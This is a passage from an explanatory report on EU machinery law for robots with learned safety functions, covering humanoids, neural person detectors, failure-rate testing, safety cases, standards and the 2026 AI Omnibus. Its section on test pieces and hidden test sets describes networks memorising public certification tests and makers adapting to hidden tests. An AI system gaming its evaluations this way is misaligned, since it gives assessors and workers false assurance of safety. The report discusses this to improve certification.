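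Section 1.3.7 requires the designer to prevent dangerous contact and psychological stress from interacting with the machine, in ways suited both to people who share a space with it and to people who interact with it directly. A robot that always stops in time can still frighten someone by approaching quickly from behind, so the engineer might set lower speed limits near packing stations than the stopping formula alone would permit. This also deals with the planner that learns to make people step aside.

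### Protection against corruption

"Corruption" in section 1.1.9 means accidental or deliberate interference with hardware, software or data. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data that are critical for compliance. The robot must be able to show at all times which software it needs to operate safely. Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties.

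For the warehouse robot, the critical items include the limiter's program, its braking figures and the boundary map. The engineer can keep them in separate memory that accepts only files digitally signed by the manufacturer. The experience the planner learns from is harder to protect, since anyone can influence it by leaving pallets in the aisles. With a good limiter, that experience is probably not critical for compliance, because a badly taught planner is merely inefficient. If the robot also learned to recognise people on site, the same interference could be dangerous.

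Designers have somewhat more help with protection against corruption than with the rest of Annex III, because a draft European standard, EN 50742, covers it. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft's catalogue page, lists secure interfaces, logging and evidence collection among its uses. According to IBF Solutions, the standard aims to protect a machine's control functions from outside interference, not to provide general IT security. In April the European Commission's minutes recorded a publication target of October 2026 and efforts to have the standard cited before January 2027. Many position papers had asked to delay these duties to align them with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but the Commission did not foresee a delay.

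The Commission's provisional guide explains only part of section 1.2.1. According to IBF Solutions, the chapter endorsed in November covers points (a) and (f), on outside influences and the software log. The fixed limits during learning are in point (d), and the duties on the defined task and on correction are in a separate list.

### Rules for machines that drive themselves

Chapter 3 of Annex III adds rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning machinery that ensures its essential safety functions without constant interaction from an operator. The robot must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. In a warehouse full of people, detection by scanner is the obvious choice. A steering failure must not affect safety, and the robot must not hit anyone on its way to the charging station.

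Where relevant, the robot must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The supervisor need not watch all the time, but the robot must be unable to operate when the function is inactive. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The engineer therefore has to provide separate maintenance access for correcting what the robot has learned.

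Section 3.2.4 allows remote actions such as stopping or starting the robot only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. Read literally, this would block a remote stop when the video fails, which is when a supervisor might most want one. An engineer can avoid the problem by making the robot stop by itself whenever the picture or the connection is lost. The robot must also perform its safety functions on its own, so a remote order to start cannot override the scanner.

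### What goes into the technical file

Two of the items that Annex IV requires the manufacturer to document are important for learned behaviour. One, point (m), is the source code or programming logic of safety-related software, which an authority may request if it needs it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as the installed software in a programming language, "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The limiter's program fits that definition, but the millions of numbers in a trained network do not, and reading the code that runs the network tells an inspector little about what the network will do.

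For learned safety functions, point (n) is therefore more useful. If sensor data control the safety-related operations of an autonomous machine, the file must describe, where appropriate, the system's general characteristics, capabilities and limitations. It must also describe the data and the development, testing and validation processes. The manufacturer writes the file before sale, when the robot has learned nothing at the customer's site, so the file can document how the robot learns and which limits hold throughout, but not what each robot will eventually learn.

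### The "defined task" of a humanoid

A humanoid run by a general-purpose model can attempt many kinds of job on spoken instruction. It might unload a van in the morning and mop up a spill after lunch. The engineer can still map its movement space, but its task is much harder to define than the warehouse robot's.

The Regulation assumes that someone can state what a machine is for. Its main definition describes machinery as parts joined together "for a specific application". Recital 21, which deals with partly completed machinery, explains this as the well-defined operations for which the product is designed. A manufacturer is unlikely to persuade a court that a robot without a specific application is not machinery, because that would exempt the robot for being able to do more. The Regulation also provides for machines with several uses, for instance in its rules on combined machinery.

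A humanoid body sold without any software for particular jobs is harder to classify. The definition of machinery includes a machine that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer has foreseen. If the customer decides what the robot does, there may be no such application. "Partly completed machinery" does not fit well either, because it covers only products intended to be built into or assembled with other machinery or equipment.

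The maker of a complete humanoid has to choose how broadly to define its task, and both extremes are unattractive. If the definition lists only a few tasks, such as carrying closed boxes and mopping floors, the robot must not do anything else. Its general-purpose model can refuse other requests, but those refusals are also learned, so they are no easier to guarantee than the rest of its behaviour. A fixed limiter can cap speed, force and reach, but it cannot distinguish mopping up water from mopping up a flammable solvent, because the movements are the same.

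If the manufacturer describes the intended use broadly, for example as "general manual work", hardly any job falls outside it. But the manufacturer must assess the hazards of the intended use, which would then include knives, ladders, solvents and boiling water. A short list of tasks reduces this work but does not eliminate it, because the assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, and people will predictably ask a versatile robot to do unlisted jobs. The most workable definition is probably a moderate number of task types, each with fixed limits on weight, force, speed and permitted tools.

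The rule on defined tasks may not apply to the humanoid. It covers only self-evolving behaviour or logic, so under the narrow reading, the humanoid is exempt if its general-purpose model is frozen and it stores nothing from one job to the next. Only the warehouse robot, which just carries boxes, would then have to stay within a defined task. The humanoid's manufacturer would still have to assess the intended use and set the limits of the safety functions.

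Older requirements are also harder for a humanoid robot to meet. Cutting the power makes a wheeled robot safe, but it may make a two-legged robot fall on someone. Annex III requires that machines be stable enough not to fall and that they not drop what they are holding when the power fails. A humanoid therefore needs enough reserve energy to put down its load and lower itself to the floor.

Its arms raise a similar problem. If contact with moving parts remains a risk, the designer must add guards or protective devices, and protective devices must prevent people from reaching the parts while they move. A robot that hands someone a tool cannot meet this requirement, so its arm must be light and gentle enough for contact to be harmless. The European Commission's expert group discussed a related conflict in April, when France presented a paper on the draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard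 for risk assessment. The draft would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical, which appeared to be incompatible with the Regulation's requirement for physical barriers. Some participants argued that guards should not be the only way to comply, and the group agreed that the draft needed improvement.

### A robot sold for the home

A humanoid sold to do housework may fall outside the EU's Regulation. Article 2 excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" if they fall within the scope of the EU's directives on low-voltage electrical equipment or radio equipment. Recital 18 gives the example of washing machines with Wi-Fi, which count as radio equipment. A humanoid with Wi-Fi would presumably count as radio equipment too, so its exclusion would depend on whether it is a household appliance, a term the Regulation does not define.

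In ordinary language, an electrical product that washes dishes and vacuums floors in a private home is a household appliance. The exclusion has an exception for electrically operated furniture, which the legislators would hardly have needed if "household appliance" meant only things like washing machines. On the other hand, the exception suggests that they wanted at least some products with powerful moving parts to stay under the machinery rules, and a walking robot that can lift a heavy pan has more in common with industrial machinery than with a dishwasher. The Regulation is also meant to protect consumers as well as workers, and under recital 11 manufacturers should allow for consumers' lack of experience.

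The Regulation's wording slightly favours excluding a robot sold purely for housework, but its purpose favours covering such a robot. If the exclusion applies, none of Annex III's requirements do, including those for fixed limits, logs and making correction possible. A manufacturer would then owe these protections to trained warehouse staff but not to a family with small children, even if it sold both the same robot.

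The exclusion depends on the robot's intended use, so the manufacturer's instructions will matter a great deal. If the manufacturer also offers the robot to hotels or care homes, it cannot easily claim that the robot is intended for domestic use, and it would be safer to build every unit to comply with the Regulation.

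## Testing a learned safety function: what evidence an assessor can get

The camera above the palletising cell is itself the protection, so a fixed limiter cannot make its errors harmless as it can for a learned route planner. If the camera's maker accepts the broad reading of Part A and asks a notified body for a type examination, the specimen will represent every unit sold, because the network is frozen. The body must still judge how reliably the camera will detect workers in scenes that nobody has tested.

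### Tracing requirements into a network

Engineers usually develop safety systems with the V-model. They break a requirement for the whole system into requirements for its parts, build the parts, and then test each level against its requirements. For a light curtain that must stop a robot arm when someone reaches in, the beams must be close enough together that a hand cannot pass between them, the receiver must detect a broken beam, and a relay must cut the power within a set time. An assessor can trace each requirement to a component and its test report. If the arm stops late, the assessor can identify which component was slow.

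With the camera, an assessor can trace no further than the network, because no particular group of parameters handles crouching workers or dark jackets. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan et al., 2026) calls the lack of a specification linking inputs to outputs a "semantic gap". Instead of a specification, the maker has a set of labelled pictures, and an assessor cannot work out from them whether the camera will detect someone carrying a large box.

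### A test piece that a network can learn

Conventional tests often use an object in place of a person. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a black cylinder from German test principles for reversing assistance systems on commercial vehicles. The cylinder is a sensible test for a laser scanner, which detects objects by the light they reflect. Black surfaces reflect little light, so the assessor can explain why a scanner that detects the cylinder should also detect most people of a similar size.

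That explanation does not apply to a network. The maker could add a few thousand pictures of black cylinders to the training data, and the network could learn to stop the arm for cylinders without getting any better at detecting people. The maker could do this without being dishonest, since the test is public and a diligent maker would want to pass it. Locherer and colleagues argue that a network could also memorise a whole catalogue of standard tests. They did not run an experiment, but the claim is plausible because training reinforces anything that reduces the error on the training examples.

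The cylinder test can also wrongly fail a network that detects people very well, because the network may ignore a cylinder, which is not a person.

### Reliability figures describe the hardware

Machine builders commonly use the standard ISO 13849 to show that a safety-related control system is reliable enough. It has five performance levels, from "a" to "e", each with a range for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means a probability below one in a million per hour. The calculation uses the system's architecture (such as whether it has one channel or two), the mean time to a dangerous failure of each channel, the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, and the precautions against a single cause disabling both channels. For example, a single channel with a mean time of 100 years has a rate of 1/(100 × 8,760), or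 about 1.1 dangerous failures per million hours. A second channel and good self-tests reduce this rate.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes machinery safety methods as mature and widely applied to guards, light curtains and safety controllers. The probabilities in ISO 13849 suit such equipment because they describe random hardware failures, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. A network's errors are systematic, so if it misses a crouching worker in a certain image, it will normally miss the worker in that image every time, on every unit, from the first day. The camera's electronics can reach performance level d or e even if the network misses every crouching worker.

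Duplicating the network does not help much either. A second relay makes a system far safer because two relays seldom fail in the same hour, but if a network misses a worker, a second copy given the same scene will miss the worker too. Two networks with different training data or sensors would be better, though the same scenes may be difficult for both.

ISO 13849 deals with systematic faults through rules for the development process instead of a probability. Engineers have to specify the safety software, review it and test it against the specification, but nobody can write that specification for a learned detector.

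### How long a test without failures must last

The body could ignore the network's internal structure and simply count its dangerous failures over a long test. If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a test without failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

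$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

To show a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours, the test must therefore run for about three million hours without a failure.

| Rate to demonstrate (dangerous failures per hour) | Hours without a failure | On one machine | On 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
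| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years | 34 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.7 divided by the hours tested, so the required test time increases from 342 years to about 541.

A maker can add together hours from different machines only if every camera runs the same frozen network, which rules out networks that keep learning. The maker could install 100 cameras in working cells where light curtains still protect the workers, and record what each camera would have done. Collecting enough hours would then take 3.4 years, which is long but not unreasonable for a product that will sell for a decade.

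The network can miss a worker only when one is there, so counting entries is more informative than counting hours. If workers reach into the opening ten times an hour, three million hours contain 30 million entries. A test rig that staged an entry every ten seconds would need nine and a half years to stage that many. Replaying recorded scenes would be much faster, but the formula assumes that each entry is an independent sample of what the camera will meet in use. A million entries by one tester in the same overalls provide little more evidence than a few. Consecutive video frames are also nearly identical, so a million frames provide far fewer than a million independent samples.

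The result also depends on where the test took place. A network that is worse at detecting people in dark jackets will have a lower failure rate in a factory where everyone wears orange than in a cold store where workers wear navy-blue coats. A relay's failure rate also varies with operating conditions, but engineers know which ones matter, such as temperature and the number of switching cycles. With a network, they may not learn that a condition matters until it causes a missed detection.

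Testers can look for failures more efficiently by concentrating on difficult scenes, such as people who are crouching, partly hidden or badly lit. However, the results do not give a failure rate without data on how often such scenes occur in real factories.

### What retraining does to the evidence

Suppose the test shows that the network misses people who carry large boxes. The maker adds pictures of such people and retrains the network. Retraining can change any of the parameters, and therefore the network's output for any picture. On the strictest view, the maker must then repeat all three million hours of testing.

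An assessor can run the old test pictures through the new network with little effort, but a lower error total may hide new errors. If the old version missed ten pictures out of 10,000 and the new one misses eight, the old version may have got all eight of those right. The assessor should therefore compare the two versions picture by picture. Even this comparison does not cover scenes outside the collection, for which the main evidence was the years of operation with the old network.

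With ordinary software, an engineer can often show that changing one module does not affect the others, so most of the earlier test results remain valid. This is seldom possible after retraining a neural network. Freezing most of the network and retraining only a small part makes it somewhat easier, but even a small part can affect every output.

Evidence about a system that keeps learning becomes more outdated with every update, so an assessment body would do better to examine the fixed limits around the learned part.

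### Learned detectors in published trials

Researchers have been building detectors of this kind for several years. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes a deep-learning system that detects and tracks people near a robot. In its three modes, the robot keeps a minimum distance from the person, adjusts its reaction according to how far away the person is, or steers around the person.

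*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a more recent monitor that has worked in a real factory. A neural network receives three-dimensional sensor points, grouped into small cubes, and predicts how much of each of two zones around the robot is occupied. The inner zone covers the active workspace, and the outer one extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the edge of the table. If the network predicts that more than 0.1% of the inner zone is occupied, the robot stops. If only the outer zone exceeds that threshold, the robot slows to 70% of normal speed.

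During the deployment, the monitor intervened repeatedly as workers approached to load or unload material. This is decent evidence that it reacts to people doing expected things in that factory. It does not show how often the monitor misses someone, because a count of interventions leaves out the approaches it missed. Even if an independent camera had confirmed 1,000 approaches without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would still be about three per 1,000. The paper calls the monitor a factory-validated research prototype and leaves formal certification to more rigorous validation.

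### Structured safety arguments

If testing alone cannot show that the failure rate is low enough, the maker can combine it with other evidence in a safety argument, also called a safety case or assurance case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines an assurance case as a structured, auditable set of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system correctly implements requirements such as safety. The maker starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly.

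For the camera, the top claim might be that the arm stops in time whenever a person enters the opening. The claims supporting it might be that the training and test pictures cover the clothing, postures and lighting found in palletising cells, that the network misses less than a stated share of people in those conditions, and that the camera stops the arm in any other conditions. An assessor can challenge these claims one at a time, for example by asking how many of the pictures show someone kneeling.

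*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a full example of a safety argument for a learned pedestrian detector in a car's emergency brake. Its top claim is that the detector meets its allocated safety requirements within a defined set of operating conditions. One branch of the argument covers how the engineers developed the detector, and the other covers how they deployed it in the car. Limiting the claim to defined conditions is important because no detector works everywhere. Those conditions are easier to limit for a palletising cell, since its maker can control the lighting and fix the camera's position.

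Locherer and colleagues want such arguments to be the "missing link" between the EU's legal requirements and the assessor's decision. The manufacturer would build its whole development process around the argument and reuse tools it has already qualified. The claims would have to be precise enough to measure, an assessor would have to be able to check the models and assumptions, and the reasoning would have to connect each claim to its evidence without gaps. They also recommend starting with simple models and compact networks, and acknowledge that smaller companies may struggle with the cost. Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act mentions safety arguments, but much of their content overlaps with the technical file. Two of the four authors work for ifm electronic, a sensor manufacturer that would benefit from a workable route to certification.

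A safety argument can look complete but be missing a step. In *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) studied a pedestrian detector that sometimes draws imprecise boxes around people. They added a conservative correction step after the detector and wrote a semi-formal argument that the step was effective. When they translated the argument into formal logic and tried to prove it with a theorem prover, they found that it needed claims and mathematical concepts they had left out. A notified body that only reads such an argument could easily overlook the same gaps.

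General-purpose models make the safety argument even harder to build. According to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, existing argument patterns are much less applicable to newer vision models that follow instructions. Humanoids also run on large models rather than the compact network that Locherer and colleagues recommend.

### Hidden test sets

A notified body can prevent memorisation by keeping its test pictures secret. Locherer and colleagues suggest several approaches, including the use of unknown but representative operational data, created to the certification authority's specification. They also suggest that the assessor supervise the project closely during development.

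Hidden tests have the same statistical limits. If the network correctly handles 30,000 independent hidden entries, the upper bound on its miss rate is about one in 10,000 entries. At ten entries an hour, that is up to one missed worker per 1,000 hours, a thousand times the target of one per million hours.

The body also has to keep renewing the collection with new pictures. Each time a maker fails and tries again, it learns something about the test, even if it sees only the score. After many attempts, it may have adapted the network to the hidden pictures without seeing them. New pictures of people in dangerous positions are expensive to collect, and no single body sees every type of factory, so it would make sense for bodies to share a collection.

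Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, propose a "technical sandbox" that could support this. It is a controlled environment for measuring properties such as accuracy and robustness, and one of the three uses they describe is assessment by a notified body. A common environment would at least make results from different bodies comparable.

### Monitors during operation

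Some evidence is available only after a machine is sold. Locherer and colleagues recommend indicators that check whether the claims in the safety argument still hold. For a person detector, one could count the consecutive frames in which the detector misses a person, and report a violation after, say, five. The maker would then look for the cause and update the system.

This kind of monitor is meant to expose a faulty argument, and would often be too late to protect the worker in front of the camera. At ten frames a second, five missed frames last half a second, in which an arm moving at 2 m/s travels a metre. The indicator also requires evidence that a person was there. Since the camera missed the person, that evidence has to come from another sensor or from someone who reviews the recordings later. The maker would also need data from its customers' factories, which some customers will not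 want to share.

A monitor helps to explain an accident even when it cannot prevent it. Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing from a trade-union perspective in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver cannot establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault because no record exists.

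### Conventional back-up devices

The most practical way to close the gap in the evidence may be to require less reliability from the network. Suppose hidden tests show that the camera misses at most one worker per 1,000 hours, and that a laser scanner fails to stop the arm in at most one in 1,000 of those cases. The arm would then endanger someone at most once in a million hours, and the maker would need 30,000 good test entries for the network instead of 30 million.

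The scanner's figure has to apply to the cases the camera misses, which may be unusually difficult for the scanner too. Dust can blind both, and a worker lying on the floor may be both hard for the network to recognise and below the scanner's beam. The assessor should look for such common causes before multiplying the two figures.

If the scanner is good enough to protect people on its own, the maker can avoid the assessment for learned safety functions by using the camera only to slow the arm early when someone approaches, so that the scanner seldom has to stop it. But the maker then loses much of the benefit of a learned detector, which is that it can tell a worker from a pallet. The scanner will stop the arm for anything in the opening, including every pallet, unless the maker adds a conventional way to let pallets through.

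A walking robot must stay upright while it stops, so a reliable stop signal is not enough. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a design with the certified safety controller on the robot, connected directly to its balancing software. The paper uses the term "fail-passive gap" for the boundary beyond which established machinery safety methods no longer work.

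### The state of the standards

A harmonised standard could specify which of these methods notified bodies should use and how much evidence is enough. In its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asked the European standards organisations for standards on self-evolving safety functions by 20 January 2026, with follow-up work by 2034. Three months later, the standards organisations' representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, according to the Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). He suggested this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. In August 2026, after the first deadline had passed, EUROGIP found no harmonised standard on AI under the Regulation.

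Older standards will fill only part of the gap. By April 2026 the European Commission had nearly finished reviewing about 670 existing standards for use under the Regulation, and planned to add restrictions where they did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. It had not yet issued its first decision citing standards under the Regulation. In September, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited new standards for industrial robots, robot cells and palletisers, but only under the old Machinery Directive. That list lapses on 20 January 2027, so the builder of the palletising cell will keep the presumption of conformity only if the standards are cited again under the Regulation.

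ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) deals directly with functional safety and AI. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements against which a body could certify a product. An earlier study of it by Locherer and colleagues is titled *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*. The ISO/IEC 22440 series is meant to turn the report's guidance into requirements. Neither gives a presumption of conformity in the EU unless it becomes a harmonised standard.

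The AI Act's standards have advanced further. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced in October that it had cited EN 18286, the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI systems. The standard can help an assessor judge whether the camera's maker works methodically, but a methodical maker can still produce a network that fails to detect too many people.

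IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four industry associations had asked to postpone the AI provisions but dropped the request, without giving a reason, when they updated their position paper in early 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation had opposed any delay, arguing that assessment by a notified body was crucial for machines with AI in a safety function.

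### Who can carry out the assessment

Only a few notified bodies appear to have a designation for learned safety functions. Besides the Danish Technological Institute, TÜV SÜD offers all three assessment routes for Annex I products. Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as 'Notified Body'* (2025) reported TÜV Rheinland's designation under the Regulation in April 2025. But a general designation does not necessarily cover items 5 and 6, and in July 2025 Germany had no body designated for item 6.

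The bodies have at least agreed on what competence they need. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) state that a machinery body assessing items 5 and 6 must be able to check whether a system meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The body must also meet some of the Act's conditions for notified bodies, but it does not need full designation under the Act. The bodies approved this recommendation in June 2025, before the AI Omnibus changed how the AI Act applies to machinery, so they may have to revise it.

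A shortage of assessors could delay products even after the methods improve. Locherer and colleagues cite an earlier warning of such a shortage for AI-based safety systems. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that notified bodies for medical devices have raised the same concern about AI in their field. In machinery, demand for assessments may stay low for a while if few manufacturers use learned safety functions, but low demand also gives testing companies little reason to hire specialists.

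A camera maker that finds a suitable body does not have to wait until the Regulation applies on 20 January 2027 to get a certificate. According to the recommendation sheets, the body can issue one earlier, but the maker can use it only from that date, and its five-year validity starts on the day of issue.

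## The 2026 AI Omnibus: machinery leaves the direct reach of the AI Act

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the maker of the camera above the palletising cell would have had to meet requirements for high-risk AI as well as those of the Machinery Regulation. In July 2026, before the high-risk requirements had begun to apply, lawmakers decided that they would not apply directly to machinery and told the Commission to write similar ones into the Machinery Regulation instead.

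### How the AI Act reached machines

Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes an AI system high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product. For machines, the second condition depended on the Machinery Regulation's list of products that may need a notified body, so the list determined both who had to assess a machine and whether its AI faced the AI Act's high-risk duties.

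Those duties are more specific to AI than most machinery law. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of its training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform users, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also have a quality management system, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

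The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the two conditions. For the first, only the AI Act's definition of a safety component counts. A component qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. One of the Commission's examples is a vision system, much like the camera in the palletising cell, that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or a lower speed to prevent injury. AI that targets farm spraying can qualify even if it is intended only to save chemicals, because a mistake could endanger someone nearby.

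This definition, unlike the Machinery Regulation's, covers components that are not sold separately. A failure must pose more than a theoretical danger, so the warehouse robot's learned planner probably does not qualify as long as a fixed limiter makes its errors harmless.

The second condition is harder to apply to Part B of the machinery list, because makers of those products can avoid a notified body by following suitable harmonised standards. Read literally, a camera whose maker does this is not "required" to undergo a third-party assessment. The Commission, however, holds that the manufacturer's choice of procedure does not change the risk class, and it gives both parts of the machinery list as examples. It argues that the obligation to follow harmonised standards is a form of stricter scrutiny, and cites a recital in the EU's 2025 toy safety regulation with the same position on toys.

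The AI Omnibus, which followed two months later, supports the Commission's position. Its recital 20 and the new Article 43(3) of the AI Act both refer to high-risk AI in products that manufacturers assess themselves. If self-assessment took AI out of the high-risk class, there could be no such products. Both passages concern other product laws, but the test in Article 6(1) is the same for machinery.

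In the Commission's view, the separately sold camera with a frozen network is high-risk whether it belongs in Part A or Part B. The same network built into a robot is high-risk only if "self-evolving" is read broadly, because on the narrow reading the robot is not on the list.

The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. The draft quotes a definition of "safety component" that lawmakers have since amended, so the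 Commission will have to revise at least that part.

### What lawmakers changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's duties apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, such as lifts and toys. Only a few of its articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, which also include cars and aircraft. One is Article 6(1), so the Act still determines which machines contain high-risk AI, but no longer what their makers must do about it. Another, the new Article 60a, lets member states allow tests of such AI in real conditions, under a plan agreed with an authority.

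The Commission must now adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's duties on risk management, data, documentation, logs, user information, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring and incident reports, and give a consistent level of protection. The Omnibus requires the acts to apply by 2 August 2028, although IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes that date as the deadline for publishing them. Since Parliament and the Council can take up to four months to consider objections, the Commission should adopt the acts by the start of April 2028. Manufacturers will need them much earlier if they have to redesign anything.

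The Omnibus does not settle whether machinery models already on sale must meet the new requirements. For Section A products, such as lifts and toys, a manufacturer that sold at least one unit before the new duties apply may keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. If the delegated acts contain no similar exception, a camera designed in 2027 will have to meet the new requirements from August 2028, and the rules on existing models will be stricter for machinery than for lifts or toys.

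Until machinery standards on AI exist, manufacturers that follow the AI Act's harmonised standards get a presumption of conformity with Annex III of the Machinery Regulation "as regards high-risk AI systems". This presumption has little practical value so far. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the only standard so far is the one on quality management. Annex III does not yet require a quality management system, so even that standard matches no requirement there.

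Lawmakers also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance optimisation, quality control and similar purposes does not count. The change has a limited effect, because another new paragraph still covers any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and the Commission's draft had already interpreted the old definition in much the same way. The main loss may be coverage of risks to property. The new paragraph does not mention property, so an optimiser whose failure could only damage goods arguably no longer counts as a safety component.

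### What binds a machine builder until August 2028

From 20 January 2027, a builder that sells a machine with a learned safety function must comply with:

- all of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, including the rules on self-evolving behaviour where they apply
- the assessment procedure that the Regulation prescribes
- the AI Act's general rules for AI systems, such as the bans on certain practices and a mild duty to support AI literacy among staff.

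The builder does not have to comply with:

- the AI Act's high-risk duties for product safety, which will not apply directly to machinery even after August 2028
- the future AI requirements in Annex III, unless the Commission makes them apply early
- any AI Act standard.

AI in a machine can still be high-risk for reasons unrelated to machine safety. If the software that runs a fleet of warehouse robots also evaluates the packers' performance, it falls under the AI Act's separate list of sensitive uses, whose duties apply from 2 December 2027. A company that supplies the general-purpose model for a humanoid also keeps its duties for that model. The EU's AI Office supervises AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, but not systems related to machinery, so national authorities would supervise the humanoid.

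Read literally, the new wording also exempts high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act's general rules, while a camera that only detects torn boxes remains subject to them. Lawmakers can hardly have intended this, but it makes little practical difference to a person detector.

### Industry's complaint about double regulation

Machine builders objected to having to follow two sets of rules for one product. EUROGIP describes the problem as having to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. The Machinery Regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) reports that the complexity of complying with both laws was the main issue businesses raised in discussions, which included two meetings in Belfast.

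The AI Act already allowed manufacturers to check compliance with its requirements as part of the assessment under the product's own safety law, and to add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management. The fear of two complete assessments was therefore somewhat exaggerated.

Industry had a better argument about self-assessment. The manufacturer of a Section A product can use harmonised standards to avoid a notified body only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's technical requirements. Most of those standards do not exist. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the maker of a Part B safety device might have needed a notified body in 2028 solely because an AI standard was missing, even if it followed a complete machinery standard. The notified bodies would also have had to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and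 few of them can now assess learned safety functions.

The Omnibus may only postpone this problem. Once the delegated acts add AI requirements to Annex III, the standards that a Part B manufacturer relies on will have to cover those requirements too. The interim presumption might help, but the Omnibus does not specify whether AI Act standards also satisfy the Machinery Regulation's condition for self-assessment. Manufacturers must also keep using two definitions of a safety component, the AI Act's to tell whether their AI is high-risk and the Machinery Regulation's to tell whether a separately sold part is on the list.

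### The unions' complaint about weaker protection

Ståhl and Romani's article in Social Europe sets out the trade unions' objections. They argue that removing machinery was unnecessary because the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. In their view, the change replaces clear duties with rules that nobody has written yet, and the Commission might weaken the duties when it writes those rules. They add that AI Act standards cannot make up for the missing rules, because a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement that already exists. They want the Commission to act well before 2028, with a clear timetable and the involvement of unions and safety experts.

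The rest of the Omnibus somewhat supports the claim that the move was unnecessary. For products that remain in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. Lawmakers could have used the same method for machinery. The change also seems to have had little preparation. According to the UK memorandum, the original proposal did not amend the Machinery Regulation, and the Northern Irish paper notes that the Commission did no separate impact assessment for the proposal.

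The unions' complaint about delay is weaker. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties for all Annex I products from August 2027 to August 2028, so machine builders would have gained the extra year even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The move to Section B does add a risk of further delay, because the duties now start only when the Commission's delegated acts apply, rather than automatically on a set date. The Commission's slow progress on its guide to the Machinery Regulation suggests that these acts could be late.

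Workers may permanently lose one protection. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to assign competent people to oversee it. These duties are in Article 26, which the Commission does not have to transfer. They would also fit poorly in the Machinery Regulation, which mainly regulates the sale of machines. General laws on workplace safety and consultation may provide some of the same protection.

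### How large the safety gap is

Ståhl and Romani write that the Machinery Regulation currently contains no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's. This claim is too strong, especially for machines that keep learning.

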